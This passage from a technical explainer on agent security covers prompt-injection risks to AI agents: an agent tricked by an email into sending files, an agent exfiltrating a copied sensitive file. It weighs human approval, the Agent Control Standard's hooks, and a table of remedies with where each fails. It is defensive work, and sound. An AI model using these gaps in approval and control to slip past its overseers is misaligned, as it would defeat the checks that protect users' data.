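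Even an attentive user may lack the information needed to judge an action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that this information may not be in the action itself. In the code repository example, the request to publish wouldn't mention the sensitive file that the agent had copied in earlier.

People may judge approval requests better when the requests are fewer and more meaningful. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject plans for being poor rather than unsafe, but they do seem to read them. This somewhat supports designs that ask once about a plan or a document. It doesn't justify relying on the user as the main defense, since testers missed more than 80% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

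### The Agent Control Standard

Developers need a place in the agent's loop to enforce these checks. General policy software can decide whether a request is allowed, but, as Microsoft points out, it has no model of an agent loop and doesn't specify when to consult a policy, what information to collect, or how to enforce the decision. Developers therefore scatter their checks across prompts, application code and separate filters.

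The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced on September 2 that it had received the Agent Control Standard (ACS) as a donation. According to its page *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, the standard defines how agent platforms expose hooks, points where outside software can inspect what the agent is doing and intervene. A company can write its policies in a common form and apply them to agents built with different frameworks. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification is a separate project with the same initials.

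For the office assistant, a hook before each tool call would let the company check the recipient without rewriting the assistant. A hook could also help with tools that run on a model provider's servers, if the provider exposed one there, because the company's code normally sees those calls only afterward.

The standard doesn't specify what the policies should be. A hook can notify the company's software that the assistant is about to send a file, but the software can't detect that a stranger's email prompted this unless the platform has also tracked where the data came from. OWASP's announcement gives no measurements of how many attacks the standard prevents, and that number would depend mostly on the policies people enforce through it.

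### Remedies and failures

| Remedy | Unauthorized tool execution | Data exfiltration | Policy bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege-dropping rule | Stops calls that the text's author could not make | Stops the agent from fetching more private data, but doesn't protect data already in the context | Helps only if breaking the rule requires a tool the agent has lost |
| Plan fixed in advance, including CaMeL without policies | Stops extra calls, but not changed arguments | Stops extra messages, but not private data in a planned message | Keeps outside text from persuading the planner, which may still ignore the rule |
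| Information-flow labels, including CaMeL's policies | Stop consequential calls that depend on untrusted text | Stop data from reaching people who may not read it | Enforce rules about origins and recipients |
| Limits on outgoing connections | Little effect within permitted services | Stop leaks to other destinations | Enforce rules about destinations |
| Authorization in the tool | Stops calls beyond the user's permissions, but not misuse of those permissions | Protects records the user may not see | Enforces any rule that developers can program into the tool |
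| Human approval | Works if the user reads and understands the call | Works if the request shows the data and the recipient | Works if the user knows the rule |
| Agent Control Standard | Provides a place for checks | Provides a place for checks | Provides a place for checks |
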